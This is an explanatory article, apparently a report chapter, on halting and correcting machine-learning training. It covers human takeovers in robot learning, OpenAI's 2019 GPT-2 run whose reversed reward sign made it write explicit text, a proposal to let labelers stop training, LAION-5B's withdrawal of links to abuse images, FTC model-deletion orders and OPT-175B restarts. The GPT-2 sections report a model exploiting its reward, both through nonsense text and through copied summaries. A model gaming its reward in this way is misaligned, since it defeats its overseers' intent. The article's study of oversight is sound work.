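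Over three rounds of practice and correction, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied everything, including the hesitation, did worse than a policy trained only on the original demonstrations.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence had published a related method, RECAP, in November 2025. As *ROVE* describes it, RECAP uses a value estimate to label stretches of the robot's experience as good or bad progress, and trains the policy on all of them with those labels. When the robot is in use, the method steers it towards behaviour labelled good. XPENG's version of RECAP counted everything after the adaptation stage as good, whereas ROVE used the value estimate to assess those actions too, and succeeded more often on average. This comparison didn't test Physical Intelligence's own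 system, and the two versions also trained their value estimates differently.

### When to step in

An operator who steps in at the first sign of trouble prevents damage, but the robot then never finds out what would have happened. It can't learn that a certain grip will fail, or discover a recovery that the operator wouldn't have thought of. Zhao and colleagues found that correcting every minor mistake slowed training because the policy came to rely on human help. They wrote a procedure for their operators:

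1. Control the robot completely for the first three to five attempts, and finish the task each time.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, don't intervene. Let it explore until time runs out.
3. If it goes badly off course twice in the same place, step in earlier on the next attempt, at the point where the deviation began.
4. If it fails five times in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

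The researchers admit that nobody can follow this procedure strictly while operating a robot, and they report no test of it on its own. The procedure also does not address danger. They could let the arm wander because the software confined its movements to a box, which was only a few tens of centimetres wide in most tasks.

Yin and colleagues gave their operator nearly the opposite rule, which was to take over only when the robot was about to drop the object or leave its workspace, and to return control once the problem was over. Their robot had a hand with 16 joints, and they were worried about costly damage.

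The threshold rule from the first section helps explain the difference. When an operator takes over needlessly, the robot loses a chance to learn, so the operator can wait longer if the robot would only drop a towel than if it might break one of its fingers.

Engineers can also make failures less damaging. Stranghöner and colleagues let their robot arm push with up to 30 newtons in free space, but automatically lowered the limit when the arm touched something. In 20 collisions with a rigid stop, the force settled at about 5 newtons (roughly the weight of half a litre of water) after an average of 0.3 seconds. Because each collision risked less damage, operators could let the robot make mistakes and even steer it into rare failures so that it would learn to recover. The collision test is evidence that the lower limit protects parts, but not that it protects people.

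### Handing most takeovers to a program

All these methods need somebody to watch the robot throughout its training. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) gives much of this work to a program, which estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task and intervenes when progress has been too slow for several steps. It doesn't react to a single low estimate, because a robot often passes through awkward positions while lining up a part. When it intervenes, it searches a memory of earlier rescues for a similar situation and steers the arm towards a promising position that came after it.

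On five tasks with a real arm, the program cut the human share to 14.6%, from 34.3% with HIL-SERL, and raised average success from 81% to 88%. The researchers caution that the program may step in at the wrong time if its progress estimates are poor, and that its memory may not help with new kinds of failure.

Its October successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns when to help while the robot is training. It chooses between leaving the policy in control, guiding the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and running a scripted plan for the task. It sometimes withholds help to check how well the policy performs without it. The human share fell to 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL on the same tasks, and average success was 89.67%, compared with 83.67%.

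Programs or people still controlled the robot for 56.04% of steps, and programs handled nearly all of those. When the researchers removed the scripted plans, success fell to zero on both tasks they checked. Some of the human effort has probably moved from steering the arm to preparing those plans.

Comparing human shares between studies is risky. Both papers come from the same university, use the same model of arm and include whiteboard wiping, yet HIL-SERL's human share on that task was 30.5% in the June paper and 63.1% in the October paper. Comparisons within each paper are more reliable.

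In both systems, a person is there to take over in situations the program can't handle. In the longest of the October training runs, which lasted 131 minutes, the person was in control for about 24 seconds. Most human takeovers came early in training, so the person probably had almost nothing to do for the last hour or more. Uber's test driver had a similar job, and we can't tell from the 0.77% figure whether the person watching the arm would have noticed a rare emergency.

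### When one button serves both safety and teaching

A takeover control that works well for teaching can be a bad safety device. In Stranghöner and colleagues' system, the operator has control only while holding down a button. If the operator faints or trips and releases it, a half-trained policy takes over again. The enabling switch on a factory robot's teach pendant instead stops the arm when the worker lets go. Takeover commands also generally pass through the robot's control software, while a hardware emergency stop uses a separate path.

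Using one control both to prevent failures and to demonstrate better technique also makes the training data ambiguous. Yin and colleagues treat each press of the pedal as a sign of risk. Their software learns to predict when the operator will take over, and discourages the robot from entering those situations. This makes sense because their rule is that the operator presses the pedal only to prevent a failure. If the operator also pressed it to demonstrate a neater grip, the robot would learn to avoid situations where nothing was wrong.

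It can also be unclear why a driver didn't take over. Kelly and colleagues trained several neural networks together to drive a car, and measured how much the networks disagreed each time the driver took over. They averaged the most recent quarter of these measurements to set a limit, and suggested that the trained car could switch to a more cautious controller when disagreement exceeded it. But if the driver had deliberately held back to let the car learn from its mistakes, the limit would be too high and the car would switch too late.

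Kelly and colleagues' test on a real car avoided part of this problem by using two people. One taught the car with an extra steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver watched the vehicle. The teacher could wait because the safety driver was responsible for preventing a real accident. A second person adds to the cost, and Uber had dropped its second crew member to run more cars. For a robot arm, automatic limits on force and movement can replace some of what the safety driver does, with an emergency stop for whatever they miss.

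A cheaper improvement would be to give the operator two pedals, one for "this is dangerous" and one for "let me show you". Either pedal would give the operator control, and the software would record which one was pressed. It could then learn what to avoid from the "dangerous" takeovers only, and how to do the task from both kinds. An operator in a hurry will sometimes press the wrong pedal, so neither should replace the emergency stop.

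## The reversed reward of 2019 and the proposal to let labelers stop training

Labelers who rate a language model's writing supply training data, as does an operator who corrects a robot arm. The operator can watch the arm and halt it, but the labelers may have no control over the training run. In 2019, a run at OpenAI taught a language model to produce the kind of text its labelers were told to rate lowest. The researchers later suggested that any labeler should have been able to stop it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes the incident in a single paragraph, so some details must be inferred from the rest of the paper.

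### How people's choices became a reward

OpenAI wanted GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Nobody can write a formula for "happy", so the team derived one from people's choices:

1. GPT-2 wrote four short continuations of a passage.
2. A labeler, working through the data company Scale AI, picked the most positive one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gave each continuation a score, r, and the predicted chance of a continuation being picked was e<sup>r</sup> divided by the sum of e<sup>r</sup> for all four. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, the first had a 61% chance.
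4. Reinforcement learning adjusted GPT-2 to write continuations with higher scores, over two million attempts.

About 5,000 choices were enough. Labelers then preferred the trained model's continuations to those of the original GPT-2 88% of the time.

A model that trains only for a high score soon finds nonsense that the reward model happens to like. In one test, the output included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" To prevent this, the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2:

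R = r − β × D, where D = log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 assigns to it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. D is zero if the two probabilities are equal, and about 4.6 if the model in training is 100 times as likely as the original to write the continuation.

### What the two reversals did

While reorganising its code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole expression gives −r + β × D, which rewards both low scores and drift. A model trained on this would normally write gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, which gives:

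−r − β × D

The model still gained by scoring badly, but it lost by drifting, so it had to score badly in fluent English. The following table shows the effect with invented scores and a β of 0.1:

| Continuation | r | D | Intended reward | Whole reward reversed | Penalty reversed as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 5 | **1.5** | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Sexually explicit and fluent | −3 | 5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | **2.5** |
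| Gibberish | −1 | 40 | −5 | **5** | −3 |

As Writer points out in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, OpenAI has never published the faulty code. Writer guesses that somebody deleted a single minus sign in shared code. This is plausible because Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces OpenAI's program, shows that the program calculates the penalty first and then combines it with the reward model's score. An error in code shared by both steps could have reversed the penalty and then the total.

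The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its sentiment was positive. Because the reward was reversed, the model learned to write only explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. Careful labeling made this worse by helping the reward model recognise explicit text, which the reversed reward then produced more reliably.

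The penalty could not prevent this, since explicit text can be ordinary English. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the original GPT-2's continuations were explicit. A model that wrote only those, in their original proportions, would make each of them 1,000 times as likely, so D would be log 1,000, or about 6.9. In its published sentiment experiments, the team set the penalty so that D averaged 10.

### Why nobody stopped the run

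The researchers were asleep while the model trained, and they noticed the problem only after the run finished. They wrote that a mechanism like the andon cord in Toyota's factories could have prevented it by letting any labeler stop the training.

This assumes that labelers were seeing the model's output that night, which OpenAI has not confirmed. In offline collection, labelers rated only the original GPT-2's writing, before the reinforcement learning began, so they would have seen nothing wrong. In online collection, they rated the current model's writing throughout the run. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that labels typically came back in about 30 minutes, so in an online run somebody would have seen the explicit text soon after it appeared. In Writer's version, labelers marked it down all night, which could have happened only in an online run.

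In online runs, the software already paused training whenever too few labels had arrived, so the labelers could in principle have used this as a crude stop by refusing to work. But nearly all of them would have had to refuse, because Scale could give one person's tasks to another.

Restarting would have been simple but expensive. If the bug was present from the first step, every checkpoint from that run was suspect, and the team would have had to train again from the original GPT-2.

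### What happens when a Toyota worker pulls the cord

On a Toyota production line, the first pull of the andon cord is a call for help and does not automatically stop production. OpenAI's phrase about letting any labeler "stop" training matches the popular picture of the cord, in which a pull halts the line at once. Even Toyota UK's *Andon* describes the cord that way, though the company corrects this in a reply to a reader.

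A Toyota booklet from 1992, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), describes how workers signal a problem. A worker who notices something abnormal pulls an overhead rope or presses a button. This lights a numbered lamp on a large signboard, the andon, and a supervisor hurries to that station. Meanwhile the line keeps moving as far as the next "fixed position", where a full work cycle ends.

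The team leader has roughly 5 to 30 seconds to respond before the line stops, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026). If the leader and the worker solve the problem in time, a second pull cancels the stop. Otherwise, usually only one segment of the line stops. Small stocks of cars between the segments, totaling no more than about ten minutes of production, keep the next segment supplied.

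Waiting for the fixed position also lets workers finish fitting a part, since breaking off halfway could cause new defects. The line restarts slowly, like a queue of cars when a traffic light turns green, so solving a problem without a stop saves more time than the few seconds the stop would have lasted.

Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, according to Steve Schifferes's BBC report *The triumph of lean production* (2007). If each pull had stopped the whole line for one minute, the plant would have lost more than 33 hours of production a week. The training company Gemba Academy gives a much higher figure for the Kentucky plant, 5,000 pulls a day, taken from Toyota's virtual tour.

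At Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, workers pulled similar cords twice a week. Schifferes put this down to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Jeff Liker, who writes about Toyota's methods, told Lean Blog that Ford had also appointed team leaders to answer the pulls, but that the company's finance department then warned that it might abolish the role. The two plants differed in many other ways, so we can't tell from the figures how much the mistrust or the threat to the team leader role mattered, but it is hard to believe that the Ford plant had only a thousandth as many problems as Toyota's.

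How managers respond when a worker stops the line affects whether anyone will stop it again. John Shook helped Toyota train workers at a California plant it ran jointly with General Motors. In *How to Change a Culture*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he recalls General Motors staff asking whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that it would give them the obligation to stop it whenever they found a problem. Team leaders promised to come within the worker's job cycle, about a minute, and then asked "why?" repeatedly until they reached the cause. They tried to avoid asking who was to blame, although they would speak to a worker who kept repeating a mistake.

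Even Toyota had to work at getting workers to pull the cord that stops the line. Fujio Cho, who ran its Kentucky plant, was most surprised to find that workers there were afraid to pull it, according to Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024).

The most important part of Toyota's system is that someone responds when a worker pulls the cord, and on the night of the incident everyone who could have responded to a labeler was asleep. Lean Blog describes a hospital whose "stop the line" calls about patient safety went to an email inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. Training can at least be stopped without a response. A pull could alert an on-call engineer and, if nobody replied within 15 minutes, pause the run at its next checkpoint, which would serve as the equivalent of Toyota's fixed position.

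### What a labeler could have noticed

The reversed reward should have been easy to spot. In an online run, the current model wrote all four continuations in an ordinary task, so labelers would have repeatedly seen four explicit continuations of an innocent passage. If the original GPT-2 wrote such text once in 1,000 attempts, all four continuations would be explicit in about one in a trillion tasks.

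Labelers could have recognised that the text was bad without realising that the training was broken. Their instructions warned them about explicit text and told them how to treat it, so marking it down was part of the job. Scale also mixed test questions into the work to check its freelancers, and a labeler could easily have mistaken a strange example for one.

The software gave labelers no way to object. It required them to choose one of four continuations, while the instructions forbade choosing explicit text. If all four were explicit, the labeler could not meet both requirements, and the data would record whichever continuation they chose as an ordinary preference. Nathan Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer in such data is often just better than the alternatives shown. A fifth option, "none of these is acceptable", would have let labelers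 report the problem without deciding whether it came from a bug.

Less obvious faults are harder to tell from difficult examples. When the researchers checked the sentiment labels afterwards, two labelers picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices, while two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time. With this much disagreement, a labeler who finds a set of continuations odd has little reason to suspect the software.

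Labelers also get used to a model as it changes, which made their scores drift in an earlier version of the experiment that used a scale from 1 to 10. If a bug made the writing worse over several days, labelers might never feel sure enough to stop training.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, but the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labelers rewarded it for this. They preferred its summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time for the articles and 96% for the posts. The researchers disagreed, and suspected that labelers were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Letting labelers stop training would not have helped here, because they liked the model's summaries.

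The labels could have triggered an automatic stop when the reward was reversed. During online runs, labelers received some sets of four continuations in which two came from the original GPT-2 and two from the current model. The team used these to estimate how often the current model won. With the reward reversed, the current model would have lost almost every time. If the two models were equally good, the chance of 20 straight losses would be about one in a million, so a stopping rule based on 20 such comparisons would have caught the bug with very few false alarms.

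### What a pull would cost, and who would pay

A labeler who pulls a cord to stop training takes an immediate risk for someone else's benefit. Lean Blog makes this argument about factory workers. Pulling the rope lights a lamp showing the worker's station number, while a defect that is let through reaches a customer who will never know who made it. Shook saw an extreme case at a car plant near Detroit in 1995. A worker fitted the wrong part and noticed at once, but the car had already moved on and the worker did nothing. The nearest stop button was about 30 paces away and would have shut down the entire line, and Shook doubted that the worker would have liked the kind of help it brought.

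OpenAI's labelers had even less reason to speak up. They were freelancers, and Scale removed those who did badly on its test questions. OpenAI observed that the labelers wanted to work as quickly as possible. If stopping a run also stopped the supply of paid tasks, a labeler who reported a problem would lose money. Paying labelers for their time rather than their output would help. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that when OpenAI returned to summarisation in 2020, it hired a few contractors at a flat rate, though it did this to get better data.

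For the developer, the main cost of a needless stop is idle computers. In 2023, Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce the summarisation work took almost four days per run on a machine that cost about $31 an hour, or roughly $3,000 per run. Suppose a labeler stops such a run after 8 hours and the engineers take another 8 hours to respond. If nothing was wrong, the stop wastes 8 hours. If the run was ruined and nobody would otherwise have noticed, the stop saves the remaining 88 hours minus the 8 spent waiting, or 80. By the threshold rule from the first section, stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 8/(8 + 80), or about 9%.

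The price of the machine doesn't affect the threshold, because the losses from idle time and from a ruined run both rise in proportion to it. Response time matters far more. If an on-call engineer answered within an hour, the threshold would fall to about 1%.

A larger workforce makes needless stops more frequent. If 50 labelers each independently have a 1% chance of pulling the cord by mistake on a given night, at least one will do so on about 39% of nights. Requiring pulls from two different people reduces this to about 9%. This requirement would have delayed a stop only slightly in 2019, because a reversed reward affects everything every labeler sees.

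The same requirement makes sabotage harder. Freelancers the developer has never met might include someone with a grievance or someone who thinks it is funny to stop a training run. A developer could also give the cord only to people it trusts. Scale already had a small group of trusted labelers who answered the test questions first to establish the correct answers. If the pause keeps the checkpoints, a malicious pull wastes the company's time but doesn't destroy the model.

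### Bad labels and the choice between online and batched collection

Online collection also let bad labels reach OpenAI's reward model before anyone caught them. Scale judged its freelancers while they worked, so by the time it identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. The team often discovered only after a run that data quality had fallen. Because online collection joined labeling, the reward model and GPT-2's training in one system, a bug in any part broke the whole system.

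The team had accepted these problems because a reward model becomes less reliable as the main model's writing moves away from the examples the reward model learned from, and fresh labels correct for this. The fresh labels made no difference on the sentiment task, where labelers split evenly between the online and offline models. But for summaries, labelers preferred the online model about 65% of the time.

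The researchers planned to collect labels in batches in future work. Labelers would rate a batch of the model's output, the reward model would train on those ratings, and then the main model would train while the reward model stayed fixed. Labelers would receive the next batch only after that. Between stages, the team could check the labels, discard bad ones, test a single part of the system, or stop.

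These breaks resemble Toyota's fixed positions, because nobody has to interrupt a half-finished step. However, labelers see none of the main model's new output while it trains, so they notice problems later. A batched run with a reversed reward would have continued to the end of its stage, and the labelers would have discovered the explicit text only when the next batch arrived. Batches therefore protect well against bad labels but poorly against a bug in the training code, unless somebody also looks at samples during the stage.

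### Labelling contracts and AI raters in 2026

Buying labels in batches is now common. Lambert describes a typical contract, worth about $500,000, in which a data company delivers a batch every week for six weeks. Developers expect to throw away more of the early batches, because they and the labelers are still working out what they want. The developers hope to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week.

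A developer can stop between batches only if the contract allows it, and delaying a batch is often impossible because data companies plan their workforces weeks or months ahead. Lambert writes that inexperienced teams may reach the last weeks with no clear improvement and still have to keep collecting labels on models they have little confidence in.

Lambert also calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process, which makes it hard to know how much labelers can report or halt today. One published example, the interface Anthropic used in its early work on Claude in 2022, let labelers add notes about a conversation and rate its overall quality, as well as choose the better answer. In 2019, a notes box would have let labelers report that everything they saw was pornographic, but as with the hospital's inbox, this would have helped only if someone read the notes in time.

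Many developers now use AI models to rate answers, alongside people or in place of them. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the rating each does for the latest models. An AI rater can work overnight, score every answer and compare thousands of them, and it loses no pay when a training run stops. It may also catch flagrant cases more consistently than people, as Anthropic's classifier did with dangerous commands in Claude Code.

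An AI rater would not stop a training run by itself. In OpenAI's experiment, it would have given the explicit text very low scores, and the reversed reward would have trained the model to produce more of that text, as it did with people's choices. The developer has to decide in advance which pattern of scores should pause the training. The monitor also needs to read the scores before they pass through the training code, because a reversed sign could make a collapse look like steady improvement. Engineers keep a robot's emergency stop separate from its task software for a similar reason.

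Replacing people with AI raters also removes the chance that somebody will object to a problem the instructions didn't cover. An AI rater might overlook such a problem, particularly if it comes from the same family as the model in training and shares its weaknesses. Developers can keep some of this protection by having people read a small sample of the answers. A reversed reward would be obvious from the first few. A fault that affects 1% of answers would appear in a sample of 100 about 63% of the time, and whoever found it would probably have only one or two strange answers to justify stopping the run.

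## The LAION-5B image collection: withdrawing data after release

A labeler with the power to stop training could halt a run at one company, but not the runs of everyone else who had downloaded the same faulty data. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes data for machine-learning research, faced this problem in December 2023, when researchers reported links to suspected child abuse images in its LAION-5B collection.

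LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each paired with accompanying text. LAION took the links from Common Crawl, a free index of the web, and never distributed the images. Developers used the list to download the images, and parts of it were used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator whose weights are public.

### How Stanford found the links

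Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the collection for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from known images. A computer can compare these codes without displaying the images, so nobody on the team at the Stanford Internet Observatory viewed abuse images.

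Thiel used cryptographic hashes, which match only identical files, and perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which stay similar when somebody resizes or slightly alters a picture. He also used classifiers and searched for images that resembled others, which can turn up material missing from every hash list. He found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them, according to the technology news site 404 Media. The validated instances amount to about one link in 5.8 million.

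LAION took the collection offline on 19 December, the day before Stanford's report came out. In its notice, LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary. It added, after talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that European privacy law required such data to be deleted immediately.

LAION later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press one day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. Thiel told Tech Policy Press that the work had begun around September. The complaint has some merit, because people who find a security flaw normally tell the responsible organisation first, and a public report also alerts people who might misuse the links. LAION acted on the day it heard, so it would probably have withdrawn the data sooner if it had been warned sooner.

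However, Stanford had reported the image addresses to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada, which can get the images themselves taken down. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the removals were in progress. Once a website deletes an image, the link to it fails in every copy of the list, including copies that LAION can't reach.

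### How LAION cleaned the list without opening the links

On 30 August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. In early 2023, it had computed hashes of the original images to detect anyone who replaced the image behind a link with a harmful one. LAION could therefore compare these hashes with lists from child-protection organisations without visiting the suspected links (LAION, 2024).

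| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION removed 2,236 links, presumably because the lists overlap. The 2,236 include the 1,008 that Stanford had validated. LAION thinks most of the other 1,228 were already dead.

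LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound and says that it refutes claims of many thousands of such links. This conclusion goes too far, because the figure is an upper bound only on working links to files that the organisations had already listed. LAION's hashes would miss a resized copy of a listed image, and the lists do not include images that nobody has reported.

To catch some of what the hashes missed, LAION also removed about 65 million entries that a classifier rated as very likely unsafe and that contained suspicious keywords. That is roughly 29,000 entries for every matched link, and most were probably harmless. Removing them is still sensible under the threshold rule from the first section, because losing a harmless link from a list of billions does almost no harm, so even a very small chance of abuse justifies removing it. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million entries,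 including most of the adult content.

People who still hold the old list can compare it with the new one and delete whatever is missing. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 matched links, anyone could have used the same comparison to find them. LAION also removed millions of innocent entries, which makes the matched links much harder to pick out.

### What the withdrawal could not reach

LAION stopped new downloads from the sources it controlled by taking the collection offline, but it could only ask people who already had a copy to delete or clean it. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset certainly had abuse images, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it.

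The withdrawal also did not affect models already trained on the images. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had filtered LAION's data before training. Even so, a Partnership on AI case study (2024) found almost a year after the withdrawal that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular means of generating abuse imagery in offenders' online communities.

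Removing every link to abuse images might not have prevented this. Partnership on AI attributes the model's high risk to abuse images in its training data and to the combination of adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children. Removing 2,236 links addresses only the first cause. LAION's stricter version, which leaves out most of the adult content, partly addresses the second, but offenders can add such content back by training the model further.

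### Changing a model that has already learned

Training spreads each image's influence across weights that also hold everything else the model has learned, so a developer can't find one image in the model and delete it. The surest remedy is to train a new model from scratch on cleaned data. This takes a full training run however many images are removed, and the developer must then redo any refinements made to the old model.

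Filtering is much cheaper. The developer leaves the weights unchanged and blocks certain requests or outputs. Filtering can work well when the developer runs the model on its own computers, but people who have downloaded the weights can remove the filter.

In an Associated Press story republished by Fortune (2023), Thiel urged legitimate platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download, particularly those that lacked safeguards and were often used to make abusive images. He hoped one older version would disappear from all but the darkest corners of the internet. This would keep casual users from getting the model but, like withdrawing the list, would not affect existing copies.

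### Ordering a company to delete its models

A regulator can force a company to give up a model if the company still controls it. In January 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had deceived users about its use of facial recognition and had kept the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts.

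The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set these deadlines, counted from the day the order was issued:

- Within 30 days, Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
- Within 90 days, it had to delete the numerical descriptions of faces that it had derived from users' pictures without their express consent.
- Also within 90 days, it had to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users.

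For each deletion, the company had to give the FTC a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that the law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit, but had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why.

In earlier settlements, Google paid $170 million in a case about children's data and Facebook paid $5 billion in another privacy case, but neither had to give up its algorithms. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order an "important course correction", according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. A company that deletes only the data keeps most of the data's value, because it still has the model trained on that data.

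The phrase "in whole or in part" makes the order simple to apply, since nobody has to work out how much a given photo contributed. If a regulator applied the same wording to LAION-5B, though, a developer could lose a model because of about one link in 2.6 million. That penalty may be justified when a company has deceived its users, but it is severe for a developer who trusted somebody else's filters.

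Enforcement depends heavily on the sworn statement because the FTC can demand records and interview staff but cannot easily tell from outside whether a model has been deleted or just well hidden. The order binds the company and people acting with it, so a similar order against Stability AI would have left every downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion in place.

Deletion can also come years after data is shared. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, in breach of its privacy policy. The FTC opened an investigation after a newspaper article in 2019, and settled with OkCupid and its parent company on 30 March 2026. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified in April that it had deleted the photos, and told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted the models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai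 says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company knows whether models derived from the photos still exist elsewhere.

### Controls that act before release

LAION filtered its links before publishing them. According to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility that abuse images would get through. LAION now concludes that filters alone are not reliable enough, and recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web also check it against hash lists. The kind of check LAION completed in 2024, if run before release, could have caught many of the links when there were no copies to track down. It would still have missed images added to the lists later.

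LAION also requires researchers who want the new version to state their affiliation and agree to conditions. This gives LAION a record of whom to warn if somebody finds another problem, but the data's licence lets recipients pass copies on, so the record will gradually become incomplete.

The most cautious choice would be to publish nothing. LAION objects that open data lets outsiders find faults, while companies that keep their training data secret also keep its faults hidden. LAION-5B supports this argument, since Thiel was able to find its faults because the data was open. A compromise would be to let a few outside investigators search a collection before its general release, while the publisher can still recall every copy.

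People can also ask for their own data to be removed, or others can ask on their behalf. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links that might expose private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them, but removed every link that matched. Such requests work only if people know that a developer has their data, and they work best before training. In November 2026, Ireland's data protection regulator asked the social network X to stop training AI on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). These people may never have used the agent, so an opt-out in its settings would have done little for them.

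### When Meta halted a collection programme and a supplier

In April 2026, Meta began recording its US employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train its AI models. More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the programme. In response, Meta let staff pause the recording or opt out but continued the programme, as Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* describes.

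Meta halted its employee tracking programme on 22 June, after an employee reported that sensitive data from it were open to the whole company. The data included private conversations and performance records. Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* attributes the halt to the leak, not to the staff's objections, which had gathered 1,500 signatures without stopping the programme. A company could make this kind of stop more dependable by naming a person who must receive such reports and may halt collection at once, without asking the team that wants the data.

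The order to stop also has to reach every computer that collects data. Some employees still saw the programme running during the pause, according to TechRadar's *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech*. A Meta spokesperson said the company was pausing the programme while it investigated, but gave no condition for restarting it.

Meta had also suspended work that spring with Mercor, which hires large numbers of contractors to produce training data for AI companies. In March, attackers had tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used piece of open-source software, and used it to breach Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta stopped because the breach might have exposed its secret training methods. Nobody had found anything wrong with the training data.

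OpenAI investigated the same breach but continued its projects with Mercor, Benzinga reported. A pause could protect Meta's future projects but could not recover anything the attackers had already taken. Contractors could not log hours on Meta's projects while the work was suspended, according to AI News' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026).

Meta's suspension had no end date, and the work had not resumed by 22 July, according to a Chinese report on Mercor's finances, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). Mercor still took in $614 million in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025. That total includes the three months before the pause, but it suggests that losing one large customer did not put Mercor under much financial pressure.

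## Stopping a training run or a release inside an AI company

A company that trains a model on its own computers can halt the run at any time and has no outside copies to track down. Most of these stops happen because a machine breaks or a calculation goes wrong, not because of danger, and engineers restart the run from a checkpoint. Stopping a release is harder, because the model appears to work and someone has to decide whether doubts about it justify a delay. Companies have also promised in writing to stop if their models become too dangerous, and those promises have been the hardest to keep.

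### How Meta kept OPT-175B running

In late 2021, Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. Engineers took turns on call, and Meta later published their 114-page logbook. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how the engineers dealt with two recurring problems, broken hardware and "loss divergence".

The run used 992 graphics chips working in step, so one broken machine could stop all of them. Engineers then paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They did this at least 35 times in two months, and the team estimates that the software restarted the run automatically at least 70 more times. Together, that is roughly one restart every 14 hours.

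The loss is a number that measures how badly a model predicts its training text. It should fall as training proceeds, but sometimes it shot up and kept rising. Zhang and colleagues noticed that this tended to coincide with changes in two other numbers:

- The model's internal signals, measured in its last layer, suddenly became much larger.
- A scaling factor collapsed towards zero. The chips stored many values in a compact format that rounds very small numbers to nothing, so the software multiplied them by this factor first. It lowered the factor whenever the results became too large to store, so a collapse meant that this kept happening.

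After a divergence, the latest checkpoint might already contain the problem, so the engineers chose an earlier one, where the scaling factor was still at least 1 and the internal signals were about to shrink. They also lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, because the same settings might have led to the same failure.

Each of these restarts was therefore both a stop and an override. The engineers also tried a different training algorithm but switched back when progress stalled.

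At top speed, the cluster could have done the calculation in about 34 days. The run took 63 days, from 5 November to 6 January, so the machines spent much of that time idle, running slowly or repeating work.

### What a stop costs

If a run stops without warning, it loses all progress since the last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces this loss, but each save takes time. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) gives measurements for a model with 20 billion weights at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Each checkpoint takes up 232 gigabytes. Saving one pauses training for 23.6 seconds, and reloading it takes about a minute.

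Let s be the time needed to save, T the time between saves and M the average time between unplanned stops. A stop will fall, on average, halfway between two saves, so

share of time lost ≈ s/T + T/(2M)

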